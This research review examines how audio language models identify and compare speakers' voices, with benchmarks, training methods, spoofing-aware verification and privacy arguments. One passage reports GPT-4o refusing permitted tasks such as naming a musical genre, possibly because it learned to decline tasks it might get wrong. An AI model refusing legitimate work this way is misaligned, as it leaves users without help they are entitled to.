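Six of the eight audio language models recognise a speaker's sex at least 94% of the time, but all eight are close to guessing when the false description is close to the true one. Most did little better than chance when the two descriptions were one level apart on a five-level pitch scale, but were right 82% to 94% of the time when they were three levels apart. These models would therefore find it hard to tell apart two women whose voices differ slightly in pitch.

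The near-miss scores may exaggerate the weakness. In the trait test, the two descriptions differ by only one phrase, which shows which trait to check. The near-miss descriptions are separate texts, so a model must also identify which differences matter. The descriptions counted as correct also come from automatic classifiers, whose average confidence for timbre was only about 0.5. Even the audio-text model of Peng and colleagues, trained on descriptions from the same classifiers, scored 72.53%, so scores near 100% are unrealistic.

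### Following one voice through a conversation

In a conversation, a model has more speech to compare, but the words may also mislead it. In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) took 606 dialogues from television, meetings, everyday conversation and synthetic speech. They selected five turns by one speaker from each dialogue, plus a separate reference recording of that speaker.

Each dialogue appears in three versions, for a total of 1,818 test items. The first is unchanged. In the second, voice-conversion software replaces the voice in one turn with that of someone of the opposite sex, keeping the words and intonation. In the third, the new voice is the one most similar to the original speaker's, according to ECAPA-TDNN. The model has to decide whether all five turns come from the same person.

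Because two-thirds of the items contain a change, a program that always reported one would be right 67% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore average the accuracy on unchanged dialogues with the accuracy on changed ones, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the twelve audio language models, at 64.7%. It detected 71.6% of the changes to a voice of the other sex but only 39.3% of the changes to a similar voice.

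The changed turns are also the only ones that have gone through this software, so a model could detect traces of the conversion instead of a new speaker. Human annotators checked that the converted turns sounded natural, which makes this less likely, but the software may still leave traces that people can't hear.

Specialist networks did no better on this task, with a best score of 64.9%. Their thresholds are a large part of the problem, because rejecting a single turn makes the whole dialogue look inconsistent. ECAPA-TDNN, which compared each turn with the others, passed only 36.0% of the unchanged dialogues. If the turns were independent, a network that accepted each genuine turn 82% of the time would pass about 37% of them (0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37).

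Results were much better when the system only had to choose which of three candidate recordings best fitted the speaker. ECAPA-TDNN chose correctly 99.2% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.6% and Qwen3-Omni 60.4%. The other nine audio language models scored below 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. If the candidates were the original voice, a similar one and one of the opposite sex, detecting sex alone would give 50%. The top three audio language models evidently detect more than the speaker's sex, and they don't need a threshold to choose among candidates.

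The original test included only the target speaker's turns. Lee and colleagues then added the other speakers' lines as text. These lines contained no clue to whether the voice had changed, because the conversation was coherent in all three versions. The table shows how often each model reported an inconsistency. The figures for unchanged dialogues are calculated from each model's accuracy on them.

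| Model | Unchanged, audio only | Sex changed, audio only | Unchanged, with text | Sex changed, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% | 71.6% | 65.5% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.6% | 45.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Omnivinci | 18.4% | 46.1% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 11.9% | 29.9% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 59.2% | 70.3% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o audio | 27.1% | 32.8% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

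When the text was added, most of these models accepted nearly every dialogue as consistent, even when a man's voice replaced a woman's for one turn. They also became worse at telling changed dialogues from unchanged ones. With only the audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported an inconsistency 43 percentage points more often for dialogues with a change of sex than for unchanged ones. With the text, the difference was 9 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost its ability to detect the change, but it failed differently, reporting more inconsistencies in the unchanged dialogues than in the changed ones.

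Lee and colleagues conclude that the models prioritize text over sound, so they judge the voices consistent when the conversation makes sense. That fits most of the results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro became more likely to flag unchanged dialogues as inconsistent. The models may also do worse partly because the prompt is longer and more complicated. Adding unrelated text of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

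Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reported 72.3% of the changes in the speaker's sex when it had the reference recording, but only 2.8% without it. However, with the reference it also reported an inconsistency in 68.0% of the unchanged dialogues, so it hardly distinguished them from the changed ones.

### Models released since July 2026

No published voice-matching test appears to cover an audio language model released since July 2026. Li and colleagues' October results are for older models. In November, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) compared human listeners with speaker-representation models rather than audio language models.

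Developers and researchers have recently paid more attention to conversations with several speakers. The audio tests in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), which reports on a model from September, include multi-speaker transcription but not voice matching. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) tests 20 models on reasoning about who said what. The closed models among them are GPT-4o audio and previews of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026), a benchmark for transcribing long conversations, cites recent studies that found a substantial gap between understanding what was said and identifying who said it.

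A good score on such a task would be only indirect evidence that a model can match voices, because a model can assign many turns correctly from the words. For example, a question and its answer usually come from different speakers, and people often address each other by name. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which dates from May 2026, is the newest general model in Hume's direct test of voice matching.

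## Why audio language models match voices poorly

An audio language model may match voices poorly because its encoder discards information about the speaker, because its language model receives that information but does not use it, or because its developer trained it not to identify people by voice. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same model.

The explanations predict different results. If the encoder discards information about the speaker, a probe trained on its output should fail to tell speakers apart, and training the language model alone should not help. If the language model does not use this information, the probe should succeed, and training the language model or the connector should be enough, without changing the encoder. If refusal training is the cause, the model should decline many questions about voices but do well on those it answers.

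### What reaches the language model

Qwen2-Audio uses an unmodified Whisper encoder. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports that a linear probe identified the speaker's sex with 100% accuracy from layer 13 of this encoder onwards, and that the connector preserved the information. But when *Beyond Transcription* (2025) asked Qwen2-Audio to state the speaker's sex, only 87.8% of its answers were correct. The two studies may have used different recordings, but the gap suggests that the language model does not use all the information it receives. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* also estimated that text contributed about 18 times as much as audio to the model's output.

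Sex is the easiest trait to detect, and finer traits may be harder to recover from an encoder's output. *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM* (Thebaud, Lu and colleagues, 2025) connected different frozen encoders to the same frozen LLaMA model and trained only a linear connector. With the last layer of either Whisper or WavLM, LLaMA identified the speaker's sex correctly about 98% of the time. For age, the average error was 2.5 years with WavLM and 10.2 years with Whisper. A network that draws on all of Whisper's layers reduced the error to 6.0 years, so some of the missing detail was present in earlier layers. This supports a weaker version of the first explanation, in which Whisper's final output, which many audio language models use, makes fine differences between voices hard to extract.

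Information can also fade inside the language model. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) trained probes to recognise seven speaking styles, and in every model accuracy peaked late in the audio encoder, at 82% to 85%. Accuracy then stayed level in Qwen2-Audio's language model, declined gradually in Qwen2.5-Omni's, and dropped sharply at the start of Chroma's before partly recovering. The probes tested speaking style rather than speaker identity, but the differences between models suggest that one explanation may not fit them all.

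The most direct evidence on identity comes from a model with no audio encoder. Google's Gemma-4-12B cuts the sound into 40-millisecond frames and feeds each one through a single linear projection into a 48-layer language model. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, trained probes on every layer with 4,620 sentences from TIMIT, a collection of read American English. They averaged the vectors over each sentence before identifying the speaker.

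| Layer | Speaker identified | Sex (macro-F1) | Speech sounds (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 99.7% (layer 6) | 0.998 (layer 8) | 0.65 (layer 11) |
| Layer 24 | 1.6% | not given | 0.13 |
| Layer 48 | 0.4% | 0.998 | 0.08 |

By the last layer, a linear probe can recover almost nothing about the speaker's identity (guessing would be right 0.2% of the time), but it can detect the speaker's sex as easily as in earlier layers. This resembles the behaviour of the audio language models that reliably name a speaker's sex but cannot tell two women apart.

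But the resemblance may be misleading. Information about speech sounds fades in much the same way, even though the model needs it to work out the words, so a property can disappear from the later layers after the model has used it. When the model processes a question that follows the audio, it can also draw on the audio's vectors at layer 6, where the speaker's identity is still easy to read. Rahul and colleagues did not ask Gemma to match voices, and they caution that a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information. Their probe was also tested only on speakers it had trained on, and differences between recording sessions may have helped it.

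### Training on pairs of recordings

If training makes a model good at matching voices, the way the training works can help to locate the original problem. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable correction. If W is the matrix of weights in one part of a layer, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

A and B are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Their inner dimension r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its strength. In the audio encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix W has about 1.6 million weights. With r = 16, A and B together have 40,960, or 2.5% as many.

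Ren and colleagues used LoRA to train Kimi-Audio on nine million pairs from VoxCeleb2, CN-Celeb and 3D-Speaker. They trained one version on random pairs and another on hard pairs, such as two people of the same sex or one person at very different ages. The table gives accuracies for some of the test conditions.

| Condition | Random pairs | Hard pairs | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 93.1% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
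| Same scene | 80.0% | 85.1% | 93.5% |
| Different scenes | 79.0% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Under 2 seconds | 77.0% | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| 2 to 6 seconds | 82.9% | 85.8% | 91.1% |
| Over 6 seconds | 89.0% | 89.5% | 95.6% |

Both versions are far better than the untrained model, which scored between 51% and 74% in these conditions. Hard pairs usually helped, but not when the scene changed. Kimi-Audio beat ECAPA-TDNN on the shortest clips by only about 21 pairs, if that condition has 1,000. This is weak evidence for Ren and colleagues' suggestion that audio language models may be more robust in noisy real-world conditions.

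In a second experiment, Kimi-Audio had to check both the speaker and the words. Before training, it was right about the words in 89.6% of pairs and about the speaker in 62.1%. Training raised these figures to 99.95% and 98.9%, about as good as Whisper combined with ECAPA-TDNN. The initial gap is consistent with the fact that training usually focuses on what people say.

However, these experiments cannot show whether the problem was in the encoder or the language model, because Ren and colleagues adapted all of the attention layers together. The encoder may have learned to preserve more of the voice, or the language model may have learned to use voice information that the encoder already preserved.

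### Training the encoder first

Li and colleagues separated the two steps in TS-SP, a method they applied to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. In the first stage, they adapted the audio encoder to identify the 5,994 training speakers of VoxCeleb2. In the second, they froze the encoder and trained the language model on 200,000 pairs to answer Yes or No.

The first stage uses an angular-margin loss. The network turns each recording into a vector and learns one reference vector for every training speaker. If θ_j is the angle between the recording and speaker j's reference vector, and y is the correct speaker, the loss is

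L = −log [ e^(a cos(θ_y + m)) ÷ ( e^(a cos(θ_y + m)) + sum of e^(a cos θ_j) over all other speakers j ) ]

The scale a (30 here) controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between the angles. The margin m (0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees) is added to the angle between a recording and its correct speaker. Suppose there are only two speakers, and a recording lies 40 degrees from the right one and 50 degrees from the wrong one. Without the margin, the loss would be about 0.02, and training would change the network very little. With the margin, the right speaker counts as 51.5 degrees away, and the loss rises to about 1.03. Training therefore pushes different people's recordings well apart, which should also help the network distinguish people it has not trained on.

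The table compares TS-SP with a baseline that adapts the encoder and the language model together, using only the pairs.

| Test | EER, pairs only | EER, TS-SP | minDCF, pairs only | minDCF, TS-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vox1-O | 7.01% | 4.37% | 0.915 | 0.611 |
| Vox1-E | 7.64% | 4.41% | 0.913 | 0.598 |
| Vox1-H | 19.31% | 9.43% | 0.999 | 0.834 |
| CN-Celeb | 16.49% | 16.74% | 0.985 | 0.984 |

Pair training alone removes most of the error on Vox1-O, where the untrained model had an EER of 32%. But the pair-trained model's EER is 2.5 times as high on Vox1-H, which only pairs speakers of the same sex and nationality, as on Vox1-E. The lack of mixed-sex pairs is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the model probably also relied on accent or other cues associated with nationality. Training the encoder on speaker labels halves the EER on Vox1-H.

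This success leaves open whether the encoder's output contained the speaker information before training, because the encoder receives the full recording and could have learned to preserve information it used to discard. A more direct test would freeze the original encoder and train only the language model on the same pairs. If that worked as well as TS-SP, the original output must have contained enough information. If it failed, the encoder would be the more likely cause, although the connector could also be the cause.

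Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training in the first stage may account for some of TS-SP's gain over the baseline. That stage took 102,375 training steps, over three times as many as the second.

That gain did not carry over to CN-Celeb, where TS-SP accepted 65% of the non-target pairs at the model's own threshold, compared with 50% for the baseline. The first stage may have taught the encoder features that distinguish speakers mainly in recordings like VoxCeleb's. The model's decisions also depend on the prompt. False acceptances rose when the question was in Chinese, and asking in English for "1" or "2" instead of Yes or No raised the minDCF on Vox1-O from 0.611 to 0.824.

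### Supplying a speaker embedding

Another design bypasses the audio encoder and feeds the language model with embeddings from a specialist speaker network. Any large loss of accuracy must then arise in the connector or the language model. The 2025 system with a frozen LLaMA had a best EER of 8.8% with this design, compared with 0.80% for the embeddings alone.

In 2026, Thebaud and colleagues fed frozen ECAPA-TDNN embeddings through a linear connector into two language models, TinyLLaMA (1.1 billion parameters) and Ministral3 (3.3 billion). They scored each pair of recordings by the probabilities the model assigned to Yes and No. Comparing the embeddings directly gives an equal error rate (EER) of 0.89% on Vox1-O.

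| Language model | Trained parts | Training speakers | Vox1-O EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA | Connector and LoRA | 5,994 | 1.87% |
| TinyLLaMA | Connector only | 5,994 | 5.48% |
| TinyLLaMA | Connector and LoRA | 600 | 3.57% |
| TinyLLaMA | Connector only | 600 | 27.01% |
| Ministral3 | Connector and LoRA | 5,994 | 14.76% |

All five systems receive embeddings of the same quality, so a language model can do badly even when its input contains the information about the speaker. With few training speakers and a frozen language model, the EER is higher than GPT-4o audio's 22.62%. A larger language model is not necessarily better, and Thebaud and colleagues could not explain Ministral3's poor result.

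They conclude that the language model needs adaptation to interpret the embeddings reliably. Two other experiments suggest that a better connector can remove most of that need. In *Voices as Handles*, Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026) kept the speaker network and the language model, Qwen3.5-9B, frozen. A small nonlinear connector turned each speaker embedding into four vectors in the language model's input format. The system was right on 98.36% of the pairs in Vox1-O and Vox1-E and on 97.40% in Vox1-H. It also used a stronger speaker network and a larger language model than TinyLLaMA, so the connector may not explain all of its accuracy.

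The order of the training tasks also mattered. Xu and colleagues first trained the connector on simple tasks, such as finding what a given speaker had said, and added harder ones in stages. When they trained on all the tasks at once, accuracy on Vox1-H was still 91.09%, but accuracy on questions that required collecting one person's statements from several conversations fell from 52.60% to 7.00%. Telling two voices apart is therefore not enough for a language model to connect a voice with what the person said.

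*SpeakerLLM* compared several connectors between a frozen speaker network and a frozen language model with 1.5 billion parameters. On Vox1-O, a linear connector using the speaker embedding gave 49.1% correct answers, no better than guessing, while a nonlinear one using the same embedding gave 86.5%. A connector that used the speaker network's frame-by-frame output reached 84.7%, and combining both inputs reached 95.6%. Training the language model with LoRA afterwards raised this only to 96.1%.

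The failure of *SpeakerLLM*'s linear connector seems to conflict with TinyLLaMA's EER of 5.48%, since both systems used a linear connector and a frozen language model. One difference is that *SpeakerLLM*'s connector had to learn age, pitch, noise and other properties at the same time. *SpeakerLLM* also reports accuracy instead of EER, and accuracy can hide useful information in a model's probabilities, as it did for Qwen2-Audio.

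A later version of *SpeakerLLM* writes out its evidence before deciding. This raised accuracy from 96.79% to 97.12% overall, and from 78.53% to 80.00% on different speakers with similar profiles. The model therefore had most of its ability to match voices before the written reasoning was added.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that ordinary audio language models fail partly because nobody trained them to compare speakers. They do not show that a language model could match voices equally well from Whisper's output. A specialist embedding has already removed much of the variation in words and recording conditions, but with a general encoder such as Whisper's, the language model has to separate that variation from the voice.

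### What the training may damage

Training a model to match voices could weaken its other abilities. Ren and colleagues expect Kimi-Audio to keep its general understanding of audio, but they tested this only for spoken words, in their second experiment. Li and colleagues leave speech recognition, understanding of content and instruction following for future work.

Savelyeva and colleagues found that improving one ability of an audio language model can damage another. They trained SALMONN to recognise speakers and detect synthetic speech. Adding an angular-margin loss raised its speaker accuracy from 80.52% to 95.50%, but its accuracy at detecting synthetic speech fell from 96.47% to 21.00%. Adding another loss aimed at synthetic speech brought detection accuracy back up to 80.01%, with speaker accuracy at 90.10%. A model may therefore need specific training to keep each ability, and a test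 of voice matching alone would miss a decline in the others.

Freezing the language model avoids part of this problem. Its answers to ordinary text stay the same because none of its weights change. The connector can still perform badly on audio tasks it was not trained on.

### Models trained to refuse

Some developers deliberately restrict how a model answers questions about a voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes speaker identification as a privacy and surveillance risk, and says that the company trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify someone by voice. The model may still use the words spoken, so it should name Abraham Lincoln if an unknown person recites one of his famous lines, but it should refuse to name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

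In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83% for an early version. It responded correctly to 83% of the requests it should have answered, up from 70%.

GPT-4o also sometimes refused to decide whether two recordings share a speaker, which does not require naming anybody. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested an October 2024 version on Dynamic-SUPERB, a benchmark with 180 tasks. Two of the tasks involve deciding whether recordings come from the same speaker, and GPT-4o tended to refuse one and answer the other. Lin and colleagues suspect that this was because the instructions were worded differently, though the two tasks also used different recordings.

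The same version often refused to identify the genre or beat of a piece of music, though neither task involves privacy. Lin and colleagues think it may have learned to decline tasks it was likely to get wrong. A refusal to compare voices could therefore reflect a privacy rule, low confidence or both.

Refusals cannot explain most of the poor results on VoxCeleb. The June 2025 version of GPT-4o that Thebaud and colleagues tested gave a usable answer to all but 0.05% of the pairs, but its EER on Vox1-O was still 22.62%. Li and colleagues scored three open models by comparing the probabilities of Yes and No, which produces a score even if the model would have begun its answer with "Sorry". All three had EERs above 30%. Refusal training might still make a model worse at comparing voices without causing an open refusal. To test this, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model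 from before and after that training.

The system card describes a model from 2024. The test of the June 2025 version shows that the card's rules may not predict how later models respond.

### How missing answers distort a score

A benchmark needs a rule for scoring refusals and answers that the scoring program cannot read. Suppose a model answers only 100 of 1,000 Yes/No questions and gets 90 of those right. Its accuracy is 90% if the missing answers are left out, 9% if they count as wrong, and 54% if random guesses replace them.

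Lin and colleagues report cases of this kind. GPT-4o refused nearly every question about whether a recording was faked or altered, and its accuracy on three such tasks was 1.57%, 0% and 0%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores measure how often the model refused, not how well it can detect fakes. Scoring only the questions a model answers can also mislead, since it may answer only the easy ones.

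Methods for detecting refusals can be inaccurate. Lin and colleagues searched the answers for words such as "sorry" and also had a language model judge whether each answer was a refusal. On speech recognition and spoken language understanding, the two methods gave very different refusal rates, and a manual check showed that the errors came from the language model. On two singing tasks, the word search was less accurate, because GPT-4o sometimes wrote down the lyrics instead of doing the task.

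The format a prompt requires may also make answers unusable. Thebaud and colleagues asked Audio Flamingo 3 for a description, a verdict and a number, and only about a quarter of its answers were usable. *SpeakerLLM* gave the same model explicit answer options and measured an accuracy of 54.5%. Because unreadable answers counted as wrong, at least 54.5% of the answers must have been readable, more than twice the share in the other test. Most of the unusable answers in that test therefore probably came from the required format, not from a refusal to compare voices.

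## Copied voices, privacy and assistants that must recognise their user

Speaker verification normally treats a matching voice as evidence that the person is speaking, but a good synthetic copy can match the voice of someone who did not speak. Whether a system should accept the copy depends on the purpose. A bank needs to know whether its customer is on the line, so its system should reject the copy. A developer making a replacement voice for someone about to lose theirs to an illness needs to know how closely the copy resembles the original, so the system should accept a close match.

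| Recording compared with Maria's sample | Bank | Developer of the synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Maria herself | Accept | High similarity |
| Another person | Reject | Low similarity |
| A good copy of Maria | Reject | High similarity |

The WildSpoof Challenge applies both standards. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes one track for speech synthesisers, which are judged partly on speaker similarity, and another for verification systems, which must accept only genuine speech from the right person. According to WildSpoof's *Challenge Description*, entrants in each track can test their systems against the other, so a recording that counts as a success for a synthesiser can also be one that a verifier must reject.

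### Judging a copy

Developers often use a speaker verifier to grade a speech synthesiser. *RVCBench* (2026), a voice-cloning benchmark, measures how often the verifier ECAPA-TDNN accepts a clone as the original speaker. Each acceptance would be a security failure for a bank that verifies its customers by voice.

The EER also has a different meaning when it is used to assess copied voices. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* that researchers compare the scores of genuine–genuine pairs with those of synthetic–genuine pairs. An EER of 0% means the copies are easy to separate from the person's real speech, and 50% means the verifier cannot separate them, which is the best possible result for a copy. A verifier that ignored voices would also give 50%, so the test makes sense only with a verifier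 that can tell real people apart.

Even then, the result can mislead. Carbonneau and colleagues split each person's real recordings into the shorter half and the longer half. Since both halves come from the same person, the EER should have been 50%, but seven verifiers gave 30% to 39%. When they added white noise with a hundredth of the speech's power, the EER between clean and noisy versions of the same recordings was 15% to 38%. A synthesiser could therefore score poorly because its clips are short or its output is cleaner than the original. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend having the synthesiser produce the same sentences as the real recordings and matching the balance of high and low frequencies in the two sets.

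The embeddings mostly captured pitch range and timbre and largely missed rhythm, so a copy might score high enough to pass verification even if a friend noticed that the pauses were wrong. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) points out that people judge similarity by degree, whereas verification only decides whether two voices belong to the same person.

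### Accepting only genuine speech

Spoofing-aware speaker verification adds a third kind of trial, a synthetic or converted recording that imitates the enrolled speaker. The system must accept target trials and reject both human impostors and copies. *SASV 2022* (Jung, Tak and colleagues, 2022) reports the first challenge of this kind. An ordinary ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 1.63% against human impostors, but 23.83% when the test also included copies. A better speaker network may not fix this, because it may score a faithful copy even higher.

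The usual remedy is a second network trained to detect traces of synthesis. When Jung and colleagues simply added its score to the speaker verifier's, the EER was still 19.31%, because the detector's scores had no fixed range. Mapping those scores to between 0 and 1 before adding them lowered the EER to 1.71%. The best of 23 teams reached 0.13%.

That result came from studio recordings and 13 methods of making copies. More recent systems are tested on harder data. The system in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had an EER of 0.16% for detecting fakes on data like its training set, but did worse on unfamiliar collections such as ASVspoof 5. ASVspoof 5's evaluation set has 32 kinds of attack and seven speech codecs, according to *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid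 Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026). A detector can apparently learn the traces of particular synthesisers, a shortcut similar to recognising a microphone.

WildSpoof's main measure extends the detection cost to three kinds of trial. With the expected frequencies and costs that Wu and colleagues set, it works out as

cost = 0.9405 × P_miss + 0.095 × P_fa(human) + 0.5 × P_fa(copy)

Accepting every copy therefore adds about five times as much to the cost as accepting every human impostor. A program that detected copies perfectly but accepted every human speaker would have a cost of only 0.095, or 0.16 when divided by the cost of accepting everyone. A low cost is therefore weak evidence that a system recognises people.

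In a July 2026 study, Savelyeva and colleagues tested audio language models on ASVspoof 5. Before fine-tuning, the models' accuracy was close to chance among the three possible answers. LoRA training on about 1.8 million pairs raised accuracy to 85.45% for Qwen-Audio and 85.84% for SALMONN. As the last section described, making SALMONN better at recognising speakers then made it worse at detecting fakes. The two aims conflict to some extent, because a speaker embedding should place similar voices close together, while a fake detector has to separate a copy from the voice it imitates.

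A version with losses for both aims and extra training on difficult pairs reached 89.30%, compared with 86.67% for the best conventional combination. Its cost was 0.19, against 0.31 for the lowest among the conventional combinations. But its EER was 22%, while the conventional systems had 13% to 14%. Savelyeva and colleagues attribute this to answer probabilities that are not calibrated as verification scores, but poor calibration alone does not affect the EER. The model must rank the trials worse, even though its most likely answer is more often right. Two versions trained to explain their decisions were slightly less accurate than one that only gave the answer (83.92% and 84.73% against 86.02%).

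### Keeping one user's secret from another

Suppose someone tells a shared assistant about a worrying medical test, and a housemate asks about it hours later. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine audio language models on situations like this, with 7,107 examples and nearly 33 hours of synthetic speech in English and Chinese. In the easiest version, the first speaker says to tell nobody, so the model should refuse everyone. In the second, the speaker asks to keep the matter "between us", so the model should answer only that speaker. In the third, the speaker gives no instruction, and the model has to work out that the information is private. The last two versions require the model to tell speakers apart by voice, and guessing scores about 50%.

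The table gives accuracy in English. The first row is Gemini 2.0 Flash working from text with labels that show who is speaking.

| Model | Tell nobody | Between us | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with speaker labels | 97.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.9% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4% | 48.3% | 50.2% |
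| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 26.9% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| Kimi-Audio after training | 88.1% | 83.9% | 77.6% |

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash without an instruction was right 85.2% of the time from labelled text and 55.5% from audio. Most of the gap probably comes from not knowing who is speaking. The model presumably has the same common sense whether it reads or listens, and it understood the words, since it correctly answered 97% of questions about harmless facts when a second speaker asked them. These results are evidence against the paper's conclusion that the ultimate barrier is common sense, not voice processing.

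Detecting sex could help a lot here. If half of the strangers are the opposite sex from the owner, a perfect sex detector would again get 75% in the second version, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini made different errors. It withheld the secret from 77% of strangers and about 25% of owners. To reject as many strangers, a sex detector would also have to reject some same-sex voices at random, and it would then reject 54% of owners.

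The trained Kimi-Audio learned from more than 4,000 hours of similar dialogues. On English recordings of 18 volunteers, it was right 87.7% of the time in the second version and 80.3% in the third. Both figures are slightly higher than with synthetic speech, so the training carried over to real voices. It did worse than with synthetic speech in the first version (82.4%), which does not depend on the voice. Training changed only the audio encoder and the adaptor, which suggests that a language model can use speaker information once it arrives in a suitable form. With similar-sounding strangers, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.5%.

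In the main test of *VoxPrivacy*, even the secret's owner has a synthetic voice. A spoofing-aware system, which rejects synthetic speech, would have to refuse both the owner and strangers, so a high score is not evidence that a system protects against copied voices.

### Recognising a friend in a group

*PALM-Bench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use knowledge about particular people. A model might have to say whether Amy is in a recording, summarise only what she said, or recommend a book that suits her. The benchmark has 2.6 million samples built around 27 people, with one to four speakers in each recording. The clips in a recording are unrelated and have half a second of silence between them, so the model cannot rely on the flow of conversation. Some questions are about people who are absent, and the model should say so.

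Untrained models did poorly, partly because they often declined to answer. Written descriptions of each person's voice raised Qwen3-Omni's F1 on recognising people in four-speaker recordings from 3.3% to 61.9%. This is still below the 66.7% that always answering Yes would score if half of the questions concern someone who is present.

Training worked much better. The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio trained with LoRA, either on single-speaker recordings alone or on both single-speaker and multi-speaker recordings. A language model graded the summaries out of 100.

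| Speakers | Recognition F1, single-speaker training | Recognition F1, multi-speaker training | Summary score, single-speaker training | Summary score, multi-speaker training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 95.4% | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| 2 | 60.2% | 94.6% | 34.1 | 78.3 |
| 3 | 61.9% | 92.4% | 14.7 | 62.3 |
| 4 | 61.9% | 90.0% | 14.3 | 71.4 |

So a model that recognises Amy when she speaks alone may be unable to pick out her words in a group. The training and test clips are different but come from the same 27 people, so this is closed-set identification. Familiar microphones may also help the model. The results do not show that an assistant could learn a new friend's voice from one introduction.

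Both benchmarks also measured how such training affects other skills. In *PALM-Bench*, training all of Qwen2-Audio's weights raised its character error rate for Mandarin from 3% to 62%, while the LoRA version in the table raised it to 13%. In *VoxPrivacy*, training Kimi-Audio only on privacy dialogues raised its word error rate on clear English speech from 1.28% to 6.02%. When over 1,500 hours of data from other tasks were mixed in, the rate was 1.23%.

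### What models infer about strangers

An assistant can also reveal something about a person without knowing their name. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 13 audio language models 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures, and asked about eight attributes. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct answers, then the share of refusals, which never count as correct.

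| Attribute | Average of nine open models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.9% / 0.6% | 93.9% / 1.2% | 4.3% / 63.4% |
| Accent | 25.9% / 0.1% | 54.1% / 0.6% | 6.5% / 54.4% |
| Age | 30.5% / 0.8% | 38.6% / 0.0% | 2.6% / 25.9% |
| Education | 14.5% / 5.3% | 9.2% / 29.2% | 20.7% / 65.0% |
| Income | 25.9% / 20.1% | 34.6% / 46.3% | 0.1% / 94.2% |
| Weight | 25.0% / 11.5% | 39.1% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 100.0% |

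The evidence is strong for sex and reasonable for accent, but much weaker for social traits. The examples use four levels of education, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time if the levels are equally common. Only Qwen3-Omni-Flash beat that, with 58.3%. It also led on income with 61.2%, but got only 8.0% on social class, which would be unexpected if it could hear a person's social position.

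Where the speech took place may have revealed some answers, since one model's explanation for guessing a doctorate partly cited the formal, academic setting. To rule out clues in the words, Wang and colleagues also tested models on the transcripts alone, and accuracy fell below chance. Random guessing would not score below chance, so the outputs probably included refusals or answers that the scoring could not match. The transcripts may therefore contain more clues than this check suggests.

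The refusal rates also depend on the prompt's wording and on what counted as a refusal. The researchers told each model to act as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler", which encourages it to answer, but they counted "I cannot determine" as a refusal, so some refusals may reflect a model's inability to answer. When they instead asked six models to be mindful of privacy, average refusals rose from 28% to nearly 100% for income and from 5% to 58% for education, but stayed at 0.9% for sex.

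### Whether assistants should recognise voices

One reason to build assistants that recognise their users is that households share them. An assistant that cannot tell its users apart has to share everything with everyone or keep no shared memory. Li and colleagues cite protecting private information as a reason to improve voice matching. A separate voice check could do part of this, but *VoxPrivacy* argues that such a check requires every user to register in advance, or separates their histories so completely that the assistant can no longer help them as a group.

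The case for withholding speaker identification is that a system that can match a voice to its user can match a stranger's voice in the same way. Anyone with a set of named recordings could compare an unknown voice with each of them. People cannot easily change their voices, and a visitor who talks near the device has not agreed to have their voice matched. False matches can also harm people.

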